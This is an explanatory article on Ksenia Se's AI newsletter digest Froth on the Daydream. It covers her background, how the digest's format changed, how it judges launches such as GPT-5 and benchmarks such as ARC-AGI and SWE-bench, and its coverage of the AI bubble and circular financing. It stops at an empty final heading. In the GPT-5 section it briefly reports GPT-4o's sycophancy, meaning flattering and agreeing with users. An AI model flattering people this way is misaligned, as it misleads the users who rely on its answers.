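# Ksenia Se's weekly digest Froth on the Daydream and its stance on AI hype

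## What is Froth on the Daydream, and what does it set out to do?

Turing Post's *Froth on the Daydream* (FOD) is a weekly digest of news and research in artificial intelligence. Ksenia Se, the journalist who founded and edits the Turing Post newsletter, has sent out the digest on most Mondays since May 2023. It began as a weekly summary of other AI newsletters. Se now opens with an editorial on a subject of her choice, followed by a roundup of short items on companies, new models and research papers. Turing Post reports more than 115,000 readers and is written for engineers, researchers, founders and technical managers.

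From the start, Se has promised to help readers deal with AI hype, meaning claims that go beyond what anyone has shown to work. Each issue is dated, so readers can see what she thought of a model or a funding round before anyone knew how it would turn out.

### Ksenia Se and Turing Post

Se came to AI from the media business. She did public relations for an art centre in Moscow, was editor-in-chief of TheQuestion, a Russian-language journalism platform, and was New York chief editor of the magazine Snob. In October 2023 she told Creativity Squared, a podcast about AI and creative work, that she turned to AI around 2018, when she was speaking at conferences for a company that sold analytics on digital currencies. The company used AI to build its product, and she noticed that she was mostly explaining the AI to audiences. She looked for something a beginner could read, but by her account Forbes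 and similar outlets pushed "the agenda of killing machines or some hype topics", and the technical sites were hard for newcomers to follow. So the hype that first bothered her was largely alarm about terminators and mass unemployment, rather than exaggerated sales claims.

In 2020 Ksenia Se and the computer scientist Jesus Rodriguez started TheSequence, a newsletter of explainers and product reviews that had 164,000 subscribers by the time of the interview. They parted because Rodriguez wanted to keep the same direction, while Se wanted a broader publication that also covered business uses and art, which became Turing Post.

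Turing Post's start date is a little unclear. It gives 2022 as its founding year, but Se said on the podcast that it began in late June 2023. In a launch thread, Turing Post listed a Google leak and Geoffrey Hinton's resignation among the topics of the digest's first issue, FOD#1, which puts that issue in early May 2023. FOD#5 is dated 6 June. The digest therefore predates the late June start that Se remembered, which may have been when the full site opened.

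She is still its main author. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes her in a biography as the founder, editor and lead writer of Turing Post, and her byline is on all twelve issues between FOD#118 and FOD#130 in the December 2025 listing of Turing Post's *Froth on the Daydream*. Alyona Vert, who trained as an engineer in aircraft control systems, joined as an editor in April 2024. The readership was about 30,000 in October 2023, by Turing Post's own count, and has grown since. Se's speaker biography for HumanX, an AI conference, lists among the subscribers Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which the digest often covers.

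### The name, and the first statement of purpose

The title comes from Boris Vian's 1947 surrealist novel *L'Écume des jours*, which appeared in English twenty years later as *Froth on the Daydream*. In the novel, a rich young man named Colin spends his fortune on flowers because nothing else can treat the water lily growing in his wife's lung.

Se explained the name in passing on Creativity Squared. She said it alludes to a dreamy world in which nobody is certain what will come of things, which may turn out "very solid and real" or "all just a dream". Her explanation drew nothing from the novel's plot.

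The early tagline was more combative. In *FOD#5*, Se (2023) promised to "connect the dots and cut through the froth" and to bring "clarity amidst the surrealism and experimentation", treating froth as something to clear away. In the podcast version, a few months later, some of the froth might have substance. The two attitudes are compatible, but emphasizing the first leads a writer to look for exaggeration, while emphasizing the second requires staying ready for a claim that sounds absurd and proves true.

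### From summary to argument

Turing Post advertised the digest at its launch as a summary of more than 100 newsletters a week. By FOD#5 Se put the number at more than 150. The digest already included some commentary, such as a piece in FOD#2 on an "era of ephemeral software", but its selling point was that people who could not keep up with a hundred newsletters could quickly read one.

The titles in the archive of Turing Post's *Froth on the Daydream* show its shift from summarizing other people's newsletters to making its own arguments. The 2024 issues include "On the Measure of Intelligence" and "No AGI without Computer Vision". The second title states a thesis, which a summary of newsletters would be unlikely to do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though people in the field dispute the definition. By November 2025,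 Turing Post was labeling the opening essay "Editorial".

Turing Post was slow to update its description of the digest. In December 2025 the topic page still described it as "What other AI newsletters are talking about – in 3 minutes". Turing Post has since replaced that line with one promising "curated analysis" of research, models and industry developments, which fits better. It estimates that the 12 October 2026 issue takes 14 minutes to read.

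### One issue, part by part

Turing Post's *FOD#104*, from June 2025, is typical of the digest's mature form. It opens with a schedule of the week's other Turing Post pieces and a request for support, since the digest is free but the longer articles are paid.

The first of two main topics is the AI Engineer World's Fair in San Francisco, where Se asked people who build AI products what had amazed them that year and what was still hype. Much of the talk was about agents. The term has no agreed definition, as some of the builders complained, but a workable one from the issue is a model that runs in a loop and performs actions. These actions usually involve tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, and serve a goal the user has set. In the second topic, Se argues that two widely discussed papers describe the same kind of breakdown. One of them is about reasoning models, which are language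 models (the type of system behind ChatGPT) trained to work through intermediate steps before answering.

The roundup that follows has a pointer to an explainer on model abbreviations, a reading list of four items, and "News from The Usual Suspects", which in this issue covers Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and LawZero, a new nonprofit from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It also has a paragraph on one new model, SmolVLA, a small system for controlling robots. The last and longest part lists 28 research papers under seven headings, most with a single sentence each.

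Two of those headings use terms that recur in almost every issue. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. Turing Post's interview series is also called *Inference*, so the capitalized word may refer to that instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models.

Se numbers the issues of Turing Post's *Froth on the Daydream*, but a few in the archive from spring 2025 have no number, including one from May on Microsoft's plans for an "agentic web". Citing issues by date is therefore safer.

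The format changed slightly again in 2026. In March Turing Post opened with a partner's advertisement, covered two topics, gave one benchmark and four models a paragraph each, and put a list of ten research trends before the papers. A typical paper entry in FOD#104 only states what the researchers did, but most entries in March 2026 also make a small judgement by saying why the result "is interesting". By May Turing Post had added a box at the top defining the week's main concept, moved the second topic into a video, and added five questions and answers at the end. The box and the questions seem intended for search engines, and Turing Post hired a search specialist in 2026, but their purpose is a guess.

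Turing Post has not announced a change of author. Its team page describes Se as the person who shapes its editorial direction, and the blurb for the 12 October 2026 issue is still in the first person.

### What Turing Post promises

Turing Post publishes a statement of its editorial principles. It announces five rules and then lists six, a slip that survived at least one revision of the text:

- Clarity over hype: explain how things work and why they matter, so that a machine-learning researcher and a lay reader both learn something from the same article.
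- Context over novelty: place each development in a longer technical, economic and historical story.
- Depth with selectivity: cover fewer topics, and go far enough into each to be useful.
- Operational relevance: concentrate on what readers can apply, build or decide today.
- Skeptical curiosity: treat breakthroughs and narratives "with the same level of scrutiny".
- Continuity over noise: build up knowledge through series instead of isolated opinions.

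Turing Post also says it does not chase the daily news without adding interpretation, publish summaries of press releases or vendor-driven stories, or pursue clicks at the expense of accuracy.

The issues can be checked against these aims. "Skeptical curiosity" is probably the most demanding, because it obliges Se to question popular stories about AI, such as that the industry is a bubble or that machines are about to take over, as hard as she questions a laboratory's announcement. The rule on selectivity fits the editorial much better than the roundup, which covers 28 papers in about a sentence each and so cannot go deep. Some news items also come close to what the second list rules out. In FOD#104, the item on ChatGPT's improved voice mode reads much like OpenAI's own release notes. It lists the new features, mentions "minor audio inconsistencies" and concludes that voice has taken another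 step forward.

This version of the statement appears to date from 2026, since it gives a figure of more than 110,000 subscribers and Turing Post claimed just over 100,000 in December 2025. It is fairer to judge recent issues by it than those of 2023, which Se presented as summaries, although the promise to cut through the froth goes back to the beginning.

### Whose view is it?

A sentence in the digest can express the opinion of Se, Turing Post, someone she interviewed or a paper's authors, and the layout does not always make clear whose it is. Readers have to tell these opinions apart to know where Se stands on hype.

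The first-person editorials are the best evidence of Se's own views. In the March 2026 issue, she discusses a paper that the AI researcher Yann LeCun co-wrote, sketches a combination of methods that she expects to work better than any one of them, and adds, "this is not in the paper, that's how I see it". She is less explicit in the May 2026 issue, where she reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI research with no humans involved at 60% or more by the end of 2028. Se treats his argument with respect, but she concludes that people are building systems that "may learn how to build the loops" in which machines learn. She gives no date or probability of her own, so it would be a mistake to quote the 60% as the digest's forecast.

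Other editorials use "we". One from December 2025 begins with Turing Post's habit of reading the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's posts ("Every month we plow through Andrej Karpathy's Twitter"). Se has the byline on the issues of that period, so "we" most likely means her with some help. It is safer to attribute such views to Turing Post, and to attribute to Se only what she signs or says as "I". Jokes in the news items should also be attributed to Turing Post. For example, FOD#104 says of Apple's announcements that "devs get the toys" while users keep the same old assistant, which is the digest's opinion presented as news.

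Interviews need more careful reading. The survey in FOD#104 groups several builders' answers under headings, mostly without saying who said what, so a line about agents isn't Se's own verdict and usually can't be traced to a named person. The wording isn't fully reliable either. The text expands MCP as "multi-agent conversation and planning", but MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data. The video of the interviews is better evidence of what each builder thinks.

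Readers most often misread the paper summaries, which restate what researchers say about their own work, often with verbs like "shows" and "demonstrates" that sound like endorsement. The SmolVLA entry, for example, reports that the model rivals systems ten times its size and beat larger ones in tests. Those are its developers' results, and the entry gives no sign that anyone at Turing Post tried the model. In these entries, the editors express their own view only by starring papers they recommend and, in the 2026 issues, by remarking on why a paper is interesting.

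A particular word in the early issues, such as an adjective in one from 2023, may not be Se's own. Se, who is not a native speaker of English, said on Creativity Squared that she used several chatbots as editors. She would write a short account, add the information she wanted to include, have ChatGPT combine them, and then rewrite the draft because she found machine prose easy to spot. She chose the subject and made the argument herself.

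## How does it judge model launches and benchmark claims?

When a big model comes out, Turing Post's editorials mostly discuss what the launch means for users or the industry, rather than whether the model beats its rivals. The scores go in the roundup, so a single issue can treat the same model in two quite different ways. GPT-5 is the clearest example.

### GPT-5 and the meaning of "better"

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it also removed GPT-4o, which many users were used to, from ChatGPT's model menu. A lot of them were upset. A few days later, Turing Post focused on their reaction in FOD#113 and hardly discussed how capable the new model was.

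Turing Post argues that the more a product requires people to learn new skills or change how they work, the more slowly they adopt it. It calls this the "Behavioral-Delta Law" and cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who attributes the slowness to human behavior rather than to anything about AI. But people quickly get attached to an AI that fits the way they already think. They come to rely on its tone and quirks, so for the keenest users OpenAI was replacing a "thinking partner". Turing Post thinks OpenAI was wrong to assume that "better" was "an objective measure of benchmark scores", and concludes that companies should look after a model's personality as carefully as their servers.

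This is partly right, because people complained so strongly that OpenAI gave paying users GPT-4o back within days, and nobody could have predicted that from benchmark scores.

The claim about speed is weaker. GPT-4o had been out since May 2024, so users had had up to fifteen months to grow attached to it. The backlash is good evidence that the attachment was strong, but not that it formed in "days and weeks", as the editorial claims. Turing Post also uses "adoption" for both taking up a new product and growing attached to one already in use, and it isn't much of a paradox if one is slow and the other fast.

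The claim that OpenAI cared only about scores is also doubtful. The roundup in the same issue lists reduced sycophancy (the habit of flattering and agreeing with users) and adjustable personalities among GPT-5's improvements. Some of what people missed in GPT-4o may have been the flattery that OpenAI was trying to remove. In April 2025 the company had withdrawn a GPT-4o update because it was sycophantic. Turing Post treats the old model's "vibe" as a feature that OpenAI failed to value, and doesn't consider that OpenAI might have had a reason to change it.

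The oddest part of the editorial is its praise for GPT-5's model-switcher. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was several models under one name, and the switcher sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Turing Post writes that the switcher's success "proves the point", because it changed the underlying model without asking users to change their habits, and that it "drove massive adoption". The editorial gives no adoption figures, and GPT-5 had been out for less than a week.

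The same issue also reprints a post by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI at work. Mollick complained that people who don't pay for the choice of model, or don't know which one to pick, sometimes get the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, and that the model might even change mid-conversation. That is hard to reconcile with the editorial's advice that companies keep a model's persona stable. The router also broke on launch day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that the fault had made GPT-5 seem much dumber. Turing Post doesn't mention the fault. The backlash therefore included at least two complaints, one about bad answers from a model that OpenAI had advertised as its best and one about a lost personality, which is the only one the editorial explains.

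### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

A year earlier, in June 2024, Turing Post's *FOD#57* had discussed the problem with scores in theoretical terms. The editorial is about François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, and his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet complained that researchers had put very little work into defining intelligence or measuring progress towards it.

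Chollet's answer is that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Suppose two programs play a board game equally well. One practiced on ten million games, while the other read the rules and played ten. A benchmark would give them the same mark, but by Chollet's definition the second is far more intelligent. The definition takes three things into account besides skill: the priors, meaning the knowledge that the builders put in at the start; the experience, meaning the practice the system has had; and the generalization difficulty, meaning how far the test differs from the practice. Without its weighting terms, Chollet's formula comes to roughly this:

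intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

A lab can nearly always raise the skill term by training on more data, but that also raises the denominator, so a high score alone is weak evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense.

Turing Post quotes Chollet's definition of intelligence correctly but describes the views he rejects less precisely. It contrasts a "psychological viewpoint", based on IQ tests, with an "AI viewpoint" that goes back to Alan Turing. Chollet instead contrasts intelligence as a collection of skills at particular tasks with intelligence as a general ability to learn, and he thinks AI researchers can learn a good deal from how psychologists build tests.

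The same paper introduced a test now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids made of colored squares, and the same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. In one puzzle, the first grid has green outlines on a black background, and in the second the closed outlines are filled with yellow while the open ones stay empty. Most people see the rule in seconds. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorizing old answers helps very little. The only prior knowledge a solver needs is of basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

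Turing Post wrote that "ARC-AGI remains unbeaten" and described the new ARC Prize, a contest with $1.1 million in prizes that Chollet had set up to change this. The statement was accurate in June 2024, when leading language models solved few of the puzzles, but it was out of date by December. That month, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on a set of unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. The contest's target was 85%, but o3 couldn't have won under its limits on computing. OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, which counts against the score by Chollet's definition.

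Chollet's group has since released harder versions, starting with ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The word "unbeaten" in FOD#57 applies only to the first set of puzzles at one point in time, so it isn't evidence of a limit on current models.

The editorial is also more skeptical of some claims than others. Turing Post regrets that talk of AGI had shifted to "doomsday scenarios" and away from defining intelligence. It then repeats without reservation the organizers' own case for the prize, that the ability to solve such puzzles without much training data is "a crucial step towards achieving AGI". When o3 reached the target, Chollet himself said that this did not make it AGI.

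### Two papers and one breakdown

Se made a bolder technical claim in FOD#104. She argued that two papers, one on the limits of reasoning models and the other on how much language models memorize, describe the "same failure" in two forms. In Turing Post she wrote that "everybody missed" the link between them. In her account, both show how a model copes when pushed past its capacity. Puzzles overload the model's processor, so it gives up in the middle of a thought, while training data fill its hard drive, so it compresses what it has seen and loses the details.

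The first paper is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023.

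On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on hard ones both kinds failed completely. The strangest result was that the reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but started to write less close to the point where they began to fail, even though they had plenty of their allowance of 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) left.

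The second paper is *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), by John Morris and colleagues. They trained hundreds of models with between half a million and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained some of these models only on random strings of bits, which have no pattern to learn, so any information a model stored about them had to be memorized. The amount memorized leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or roughly 675 megabytes for the largest model.

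Then they trained models on real text. The models memorized until they reached capacity, and after that they increasingly picked up general patterns. Error on unseen text rose as the amount of data approached that capacity, then fell once the data exceeded it. Researchers call this rise and fall double descent.

Se's claim doesn't follow from these results. The main problem is that she describes an improvement in the second paper as a breakdown. A model that can't store every sentence has to find regularities instead, and then it does better on new text. Se calls this failure "forced generalization", but it is roughly what people train language models to do. The model does lose the ability to recite particular passages, as she says, but for most purposes that is a good trade.

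The Apple results don't fit the idea of an overloaded processor very well either. One model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. If the number of steps overloaded it, it should have done worse on the Tower of Hanoi. Apple's researchers suggested that the model may have seen few examples of the larger river-crossing puzzles in training. That would connect reasoning to memory, though in a different way from Se's. And a model that stops with most of its token allowance unused hasn't run out of space the way a full hard drive has.

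Se wrote before the replies to Apple's paper appeared, and they make its result harder to interpret. The best-known came from Alex Lawsen, who listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author and later explained that the paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. Lawsen was right that some of Apple's larger river-crossing puzzles have no solution, so the researchers were marking models wrong for not solving them. He also argued that models cut their answers short because the full list of moves wouldn't fit, and found that the models could write a short program to solve the fifteen-disk puzzle.

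The token limit explains only some of the failures. At roughly ten tokens a move, the ten-disk solution needs about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit, and the models were already failing there. But their success with programs suggests that a model can produce the right method and still make mistakes when writing out a thousand moves. "Reasoning collapse", the phrase Se took from the debate, covers both problems.

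She is still right that models have finite capacity and can produce fluent text when they are wrong, but she didn't need the two papers to make either point. She ended by reassuring readers that the models "are still just a technology with a bunch of technological bottlenecks". The analogy is neat and memorable, and it supports that conclusion better than the experiments do.

### Scores in the roundup

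Turing Post interprets much less in the roundup. The GPT-5 entry in FOD#113 is largely a list of scores, including 94.6% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects. Turing Post credits "researchers from OpenAI" and links to the company's announcement, but writes that the model "achieves" these scores and adds no comment. The same issue's editorial criticizes OpenAI for relying on benchmark scores.

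A caveat would have helped readers interpret GPT-5's coding score. The next entry lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 74.5% on the same benchmark and gives the test's size as 500 tasks. On 500 tasks, the 0.4-point gap between the models would be two tasks. But OpenAI had left out 23 tasks because they wouldn't run properly on its systems. If those count as failures, GPT-5 drops to about 71% and falls behind Claude. That is too harsh, since GPT-5 might have solved some of them. Still, a reader who compares the two entries will probably conclude that GPT-5 is slightly ahead, and the scores aren't enough to establish that.

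The conditions of a test can matter even more. The same list includes Goedel-Prover-V2, a system that writes mathematical proofs for a computer to check, and gives its smaller version's score as 84.6% "pass@32", meaning that a problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds. For a harder set of problems, the figure is 184 attempts. Many attempts are a reasonable way to use such a system because the computer rejects bad proofs, but the score isn't comparable with one from a single try, which the entry doesn't explain.

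Turing Post has reported that benchmark scores can be unreliable. It devoted an issue in March 2025 to what it calls "benchmark problems", including saturation, when the best models all score near the top and a test no longer separates them. The paper list in FOD#104 includes a study which found that tiny changes in how researchers run a test can greatly inflate a model's apparent performance. FOD#57 lists LiveBench, a benchmark that keeps replacing its questions because old ones leak into training data. But the digest describes new models a few lines away without taking these warnings into account.

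Turing Post is blunter about products its editors can try themselves. Under the heading "Luma Dream Machine Underwhelms", it dismissed a new video generator in June 2024 with "Though it's free, it's useless" and invited readers to look at an example. Readers could check this judgement by using the product, although one example is thin support for "useless". But Turing Post was less skeptical of Microsoft in the same news section. It reported that the company had delayed Recall, a feature that tracks what people do on their computers, because of privacy concerns. It concluded that the delay "underscores Microsoft's commitment to security", without asking why Microsoft had been about to release the feature.

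The builders Se interviewed for FOD#104 are in some ways a better guide than benchmark scores, because they use the tools in their own work and described failures as well as successes. One woke up to find that an agent had finished coding tasks better than they could have themselves. Others told her that coding agents still made many mistakes and needed "babysitting". These are anecdotes, though, from people at an AI engineering conference, most of whom presumably like the technology.

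### Launches in 2026

By 2026 Turing Post was treating at least some major launches differently. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March, Turing Post gave it three sentences in the news section of FOD#143 and included no scores. It reported that OpenAI was "positioning it" as its most capable model for professional work, which attributes the claim to OpenAI. The last sentence is less careful. It says the model "aims to spend less time chatting" and more time getting the job done, which could have come from an advertisement. The item doesn't indicate whether anyone at Turing Post had used the model or how it compared with the previous one.

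Scores were still common elsewhere in that issue. Olmo Hybrid, an open model from the research institute Ai2, gets 85.0 on a test of handling long texts, against 70.9 for an earlier Olmo model. The issue again prints the developers' figures without comment, though they are more useful than the GPT-5 list because they include a named predecessor for comparison. It also highlights a new benchmark from Princeton researchers in which models must ask questions to solve a puzzle, and reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash "leads with 30.4% accuracy". The set has 46 puzzles, so the score matches 14 correct answers, and each further puzzle would add about two points. Turing Post prints the size of the set but doesn't point out that a narrow lead on it would mean little.

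Se examined the claim more closely in that issue's editorial. LeCun and his co-authors had proposed "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as a goal for the field. She compared the definition with the research program LeCun had published in 2022, found much the same agenda, and judged that the shift "looks more rhetorical than technical". The roundup would be better if it applied this simple check to new models more often.

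In FOD#151, from early May 2026, the models section lists only three models and gives a reason to pay attention to each. Turing Post picks out GLM-5V-Turbo, which works with images and video, because its developers treat vision as part of how an agent acts rather than as an extra input. It reads Mistral Medium 3.5 as a sign that companies are replacing specialized models with general ones. The section gives one performance figure, that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni can process up to nine times as much as other open models of its type in the same time, and presents it as part of how Nvidia "frames" the model.

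These entries read better than the lists of 2025 and are less likely to include a misleading number, but they also give readers less to check. Someone choosing a model for programming learns that Mistral Medium 3.5 has 128 billion parameters and combines reasoning with coding, but not whether it writes better code than the models it replaces.

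## How does it treat funding news and talk of an AI bubble?

In October 2025, Turing Post devoted the editorial of FOD#122 to the idea that AI companies may be spending more than they can earn back. Most funding news gets only two or three sentences in the roundup, in a tone that ranges from warm to sarcastic, but this was a full argument. Unusually for a piece about a bubble, it starts from how reasoning models work.

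### What a thinking token costs

Users usually don't see most of the text that a reasoning model writes before it replies. Turing Post calls the pieces of this text thinking tokens. Every token takes computing time, hidden or not, so a short reply can take as much computing time as several pages of text.

Turing Post traces the practice to the prompt "Let's think step by step", which made older models reason on screen, and the term to a 2024 paper by David Herel and Tomas Mikolov. Herel and Mikolov's tokens are blank markers that give a model extra time to compute, while today's reasoning models write working notes. Both use computing power, which is what matters for the argument.

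The editorial describes how researchers were already trying to make this cheaper. Some shorten the hidden text. A method called NoWait stops the model from writing fillers such as "Hmm" and "Wait". Turing Post reports that this shortens the reasoning by roughly 40% without making answers less accurate. Others have the model reason without words. Tiny Recursive Models, which have only 7 million parameters, repeatedly revise an answer and beat some of the largest language models on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

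Suppose generating a million tokens costs $10. An answer with 500 visible tokens and 4,500 hidden ones then costs 5 cents. Cutting the hidden tokens by 40% reduces the total from 5,000 to 3,200 and the cost to 3.2 cents, a saving of 36%. On an easier question with only 500 hidden tokens, the same cut saves 20%.

### From hidden text to circular deals

Turing Post then connects this cost to the way AI companies were paying for data centers. The argument goes roughly like this:

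1. Hidden reasoning makes answers more reliable, so companies use more of it.
2. It also makes each answer more expensive, and companies serve billions of answers.
3. To get enough chips, they are building data centers at record cost, partly with their suppliers' money.
4. This spending can therefore "only make sense if reasoning efficiency improves faster than compute costs rise".

The third step covers circular deals. In the main example, Nvidia invests in OpenAI, which fills its data centers with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia records the sales as revenue, although some of the cash was its own. This isn't necessarily wrong, since suppliers often finance their customers, and it works if OpenAI's users eventually pay enough. If they don't, Nvidia loses an investment and a very large customer at the same time.

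Turing Post took its account of the deals from a Bloomberg article. The link to thinking tokens seems to be its own addition. Its figures are mostly right, but it describes some of them loosely:

- **Nvidia's $100 billion.** Turing Post wrote that Nvidia "will invest up to" this sum. Nvidia and OpenAI had signed only a letter of intent, under which the money would come in stages as OpenAI built data centers. The commentator Tarry Singh reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has since made clear that the $100 billion wasn't a literal check.
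- **Oracle's $300 billion.** The Wall Street Journal reported this contract, for about five years of computing, on 10 September 2025. That was before Nvidia's announcement, so it didn't follow "within days", as the editorial has it.
- **AMD's shares.** The editorial mentions only that OpenAI gets equity. NextDraft's *The Circular File* explains that AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares, for up to ten percent of AMD at a penny a share. Here the customer gets a stake in the supplier, the reverse of the Nvidia deal.
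- **Oracle's 14 cents.** Turing Post gives no source for its figure of about 14 cents' profit per dollar of "AI server sales". It matches a report in The Information that Oracle had made $125 million in gross profit on about $900 million from renting out servers with Nvidia chips. The figure covers one quarter, and gross profit leaves out many of a company's costs.

Oracle is a poor example in any case. Turing Post calls its margin fragile "when each generation demands more thought per answer", but Oracle rents out servers rather than selling answers. If OpenAI's models need more computation per answer, OpenAI has to pay for more servers, and Oracle gets more business at its existing margin. Oracle is in trouble only if OpenAI can't pay, which is a real but separate risk.

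The "only" in step four is too strong as well. What a company earns on an answer is

profit = price − (number of tokens × cost per token)

and Turing Post's condition ignores the price. Suppose the company in the example above sells its 5-cent answer for 6 cents. The 40% cut raises its profit from 1 cent to 2.8 cents. But if longer reasoning makes the answer good enough to sell for 10 cents, the profit is 5 cents with no cut at all. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, puts the price of tokens somewhere between what they cost the seller and what they are worth to the buyer, and adds that nobody knows either number yet.

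Turing Post nearly corrects this itself. It ends the editorial by saying that everything depends on how many thinking tokens a model must generate "before it earns one dollar back". That ratio includes revenue but not the cost of a token, which the earlier condition covered. The ratio and the condition together would make a decent test.

More efficient reasoning could also make a bubble worse. If each answer needed a tenth of the computing and people asked for no more answers than before, most of the new data centers would stand idle. The builders need efficiency to improve and usage to grow even faster. Turing Post presents efficiency as the solution and hardly discusses whether usage will grow enough.

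### Costs, revenue and capacity since then

The price of any given level of AI ability has kept falling. *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, from the venture capital firm Wing VC, puts the fall at roughly tenfold a year for four years running. But customers don't stay with last year's level of ability. The FinOps Foundation, a group for people who manage companies' computing bills, found in 2026 that list prices were falling more slowly, and mostly for basic models. It also found that reasoning and agent tasks use five to thirty times as many tokens as an equivalent chat. Even if NoWait's 40% saving applied to all of those tokens, such tasks would still need three to eighteen times as many as a chat, so Turing Post was right about this part.

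Revenue has grown much faster than the editorial's gloom suggests. Contrary Research's *Anthropic Momentum Builds, Data Centers Go Green, Private Weapons-Grade Plutonium* reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. Investors had just valued the company at $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February. The revenue is better evidence than the valuation, because the investors in that round included Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory chips for AI data centers. In August the newsletter The Brrr reported that Google's cloud business had grown 82% and had an operating margin of 35.6%. Those figures cover all of Google's cloud services, so the margin isn't directly comparable with Oracle's 14 cents, but it is evidence against the idea that running AI for customers is a thin-margin business for everyone.

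Turing Post had warned that without cheaper reasoning each new data center would become "a warehouse of invisible thinking tokens waiting to be monetized". By spring 2026 a shortage looked more likely. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that if the world's newest Nvidia chips all ran one large open model, they could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, depending mostly on how much text the model had to read first. Epoch AI expected this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year, while its rough measures of demand, such as the tokens Google processes, were growing about tenfold. If both trends continued, it expected the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

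This is good evidence that data centers won't sit empty, but weaker evidence that they will pay for themselves. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, and it measures demand at current prices, so tokens that a company sells at a loss also count as demand.

The financing still gives reason to worry. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, and The Brrr reported that its free cash flow, the money left after such spending, had turned negative over the past year. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Nvidia's free cash flow fell from $48.5 billion to $21.3 billion in a single quarter. It also listed future Nvidia commitments totaling $366 billion, including $279 billion for supplies and manufacturing capacity and $25 billion for investments in other companies. Charu Chanana, an investment strategist at Saxo, told Fortune that she wasn't calling this a circular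 bubble, but she didn't rule it out.

There have been more circular deals. In April 2026, Google planned to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, which rents Google's computers, according to *Google stakes up to $40B on Anthropic* (AI the News That's Fit to Prompt, 2026). Amazon had made a similar deal a day earlier, putting in $5 billion against $100 billion of cloud spending. When Meta agreed to buy chips from AMD, Evans (2026) headed the item "more circular revenue".

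Turing Post identified a real risk in October 2025, but its account of what would decide the outcome was too narrow. By late August 2026 the bubble, if there was one, hadn't burst, and customers' willingness to pay had mattered at least as much as shorter reasoning.

### Two sentences on a billion dollars

In the roundup, Turing Post rarely asks how a company will spend its money or earn it back. When the French company Mistral raised $645 million in June 2024, Turing Post called it "a bastion of open-source AI" and pointed readers to its own profile of the company. It didn't mention in the item that Mistral had kept its most capable model, Mistral Large, closed since February. A few lines down, Turing Post reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had doubled to $3.4 billion and remarked that, whatever drama OpenAI creates, "they also deliver things that work".

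A more skeptical item in FOD#122 covers Reflection AI, which had raised $2 billion to build open models in the United States. Turing Post listed the company's claims and backers, then added, "Not really clear though if we really need it." The question is fair, but the item gives no reason for the doubt. It also doesn't connect the investment to the same issue's editorial. Nvidia was one of the backers, and a laboratory that trains large models is a natural customer for Nvidia's chips, so this looks like a smaller version of the deal the editorial raises concerns about. By May 2026 the digest was listing Reflection among the companies with classified Pentagon contracts, so at least one customer saw a use for it.

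The week before, Turing Post had put a funding round in its headline, "$300 million to start – a big promise for science". The sum matches the round raised by Periodic Labs, which wants AI systems to direct and analyze scientific experiments run by robots. "Promise" was the right word, since ETCentric's *AI Startup Periodic Labs Raises $300M for Scientific Research* (2025) describes a company that had hired more than 20 researchers from leading laboratories and was working out of a makeshift facility.

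In 2026 the tone is drier. Se's editorial that May mentions a month-old start-up called Recursive Superintelligence that had raised $500 million, and comments, "So, you know, it's all serious." She is joking, and clearly doesn't take the sum as proof of anything. She had been less wary in March, when Yann LeCun's company AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion. Turing Post updated its editorial with the news only to show that LeCun hadn't dropped the term AMI, and didn't discuss whether the company was worth the money.

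The digest sometimes leaves out a large funding round. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. In *Anthropic raises $30 billion*, Oreskovic (2026) took this as a sign that the AI arms race had no end in sight. The next issue of the digest, which was short because of a public holiday, has no item on it. In that issue's editorial in Turing Post, Se argued with a viral essay about AI and jobs, and advised readers to treat AI "like a power tool with a marketing department". None of the issues from mid-February, early March or early May 2026 returns to circular financing.

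### Who pays for the digest

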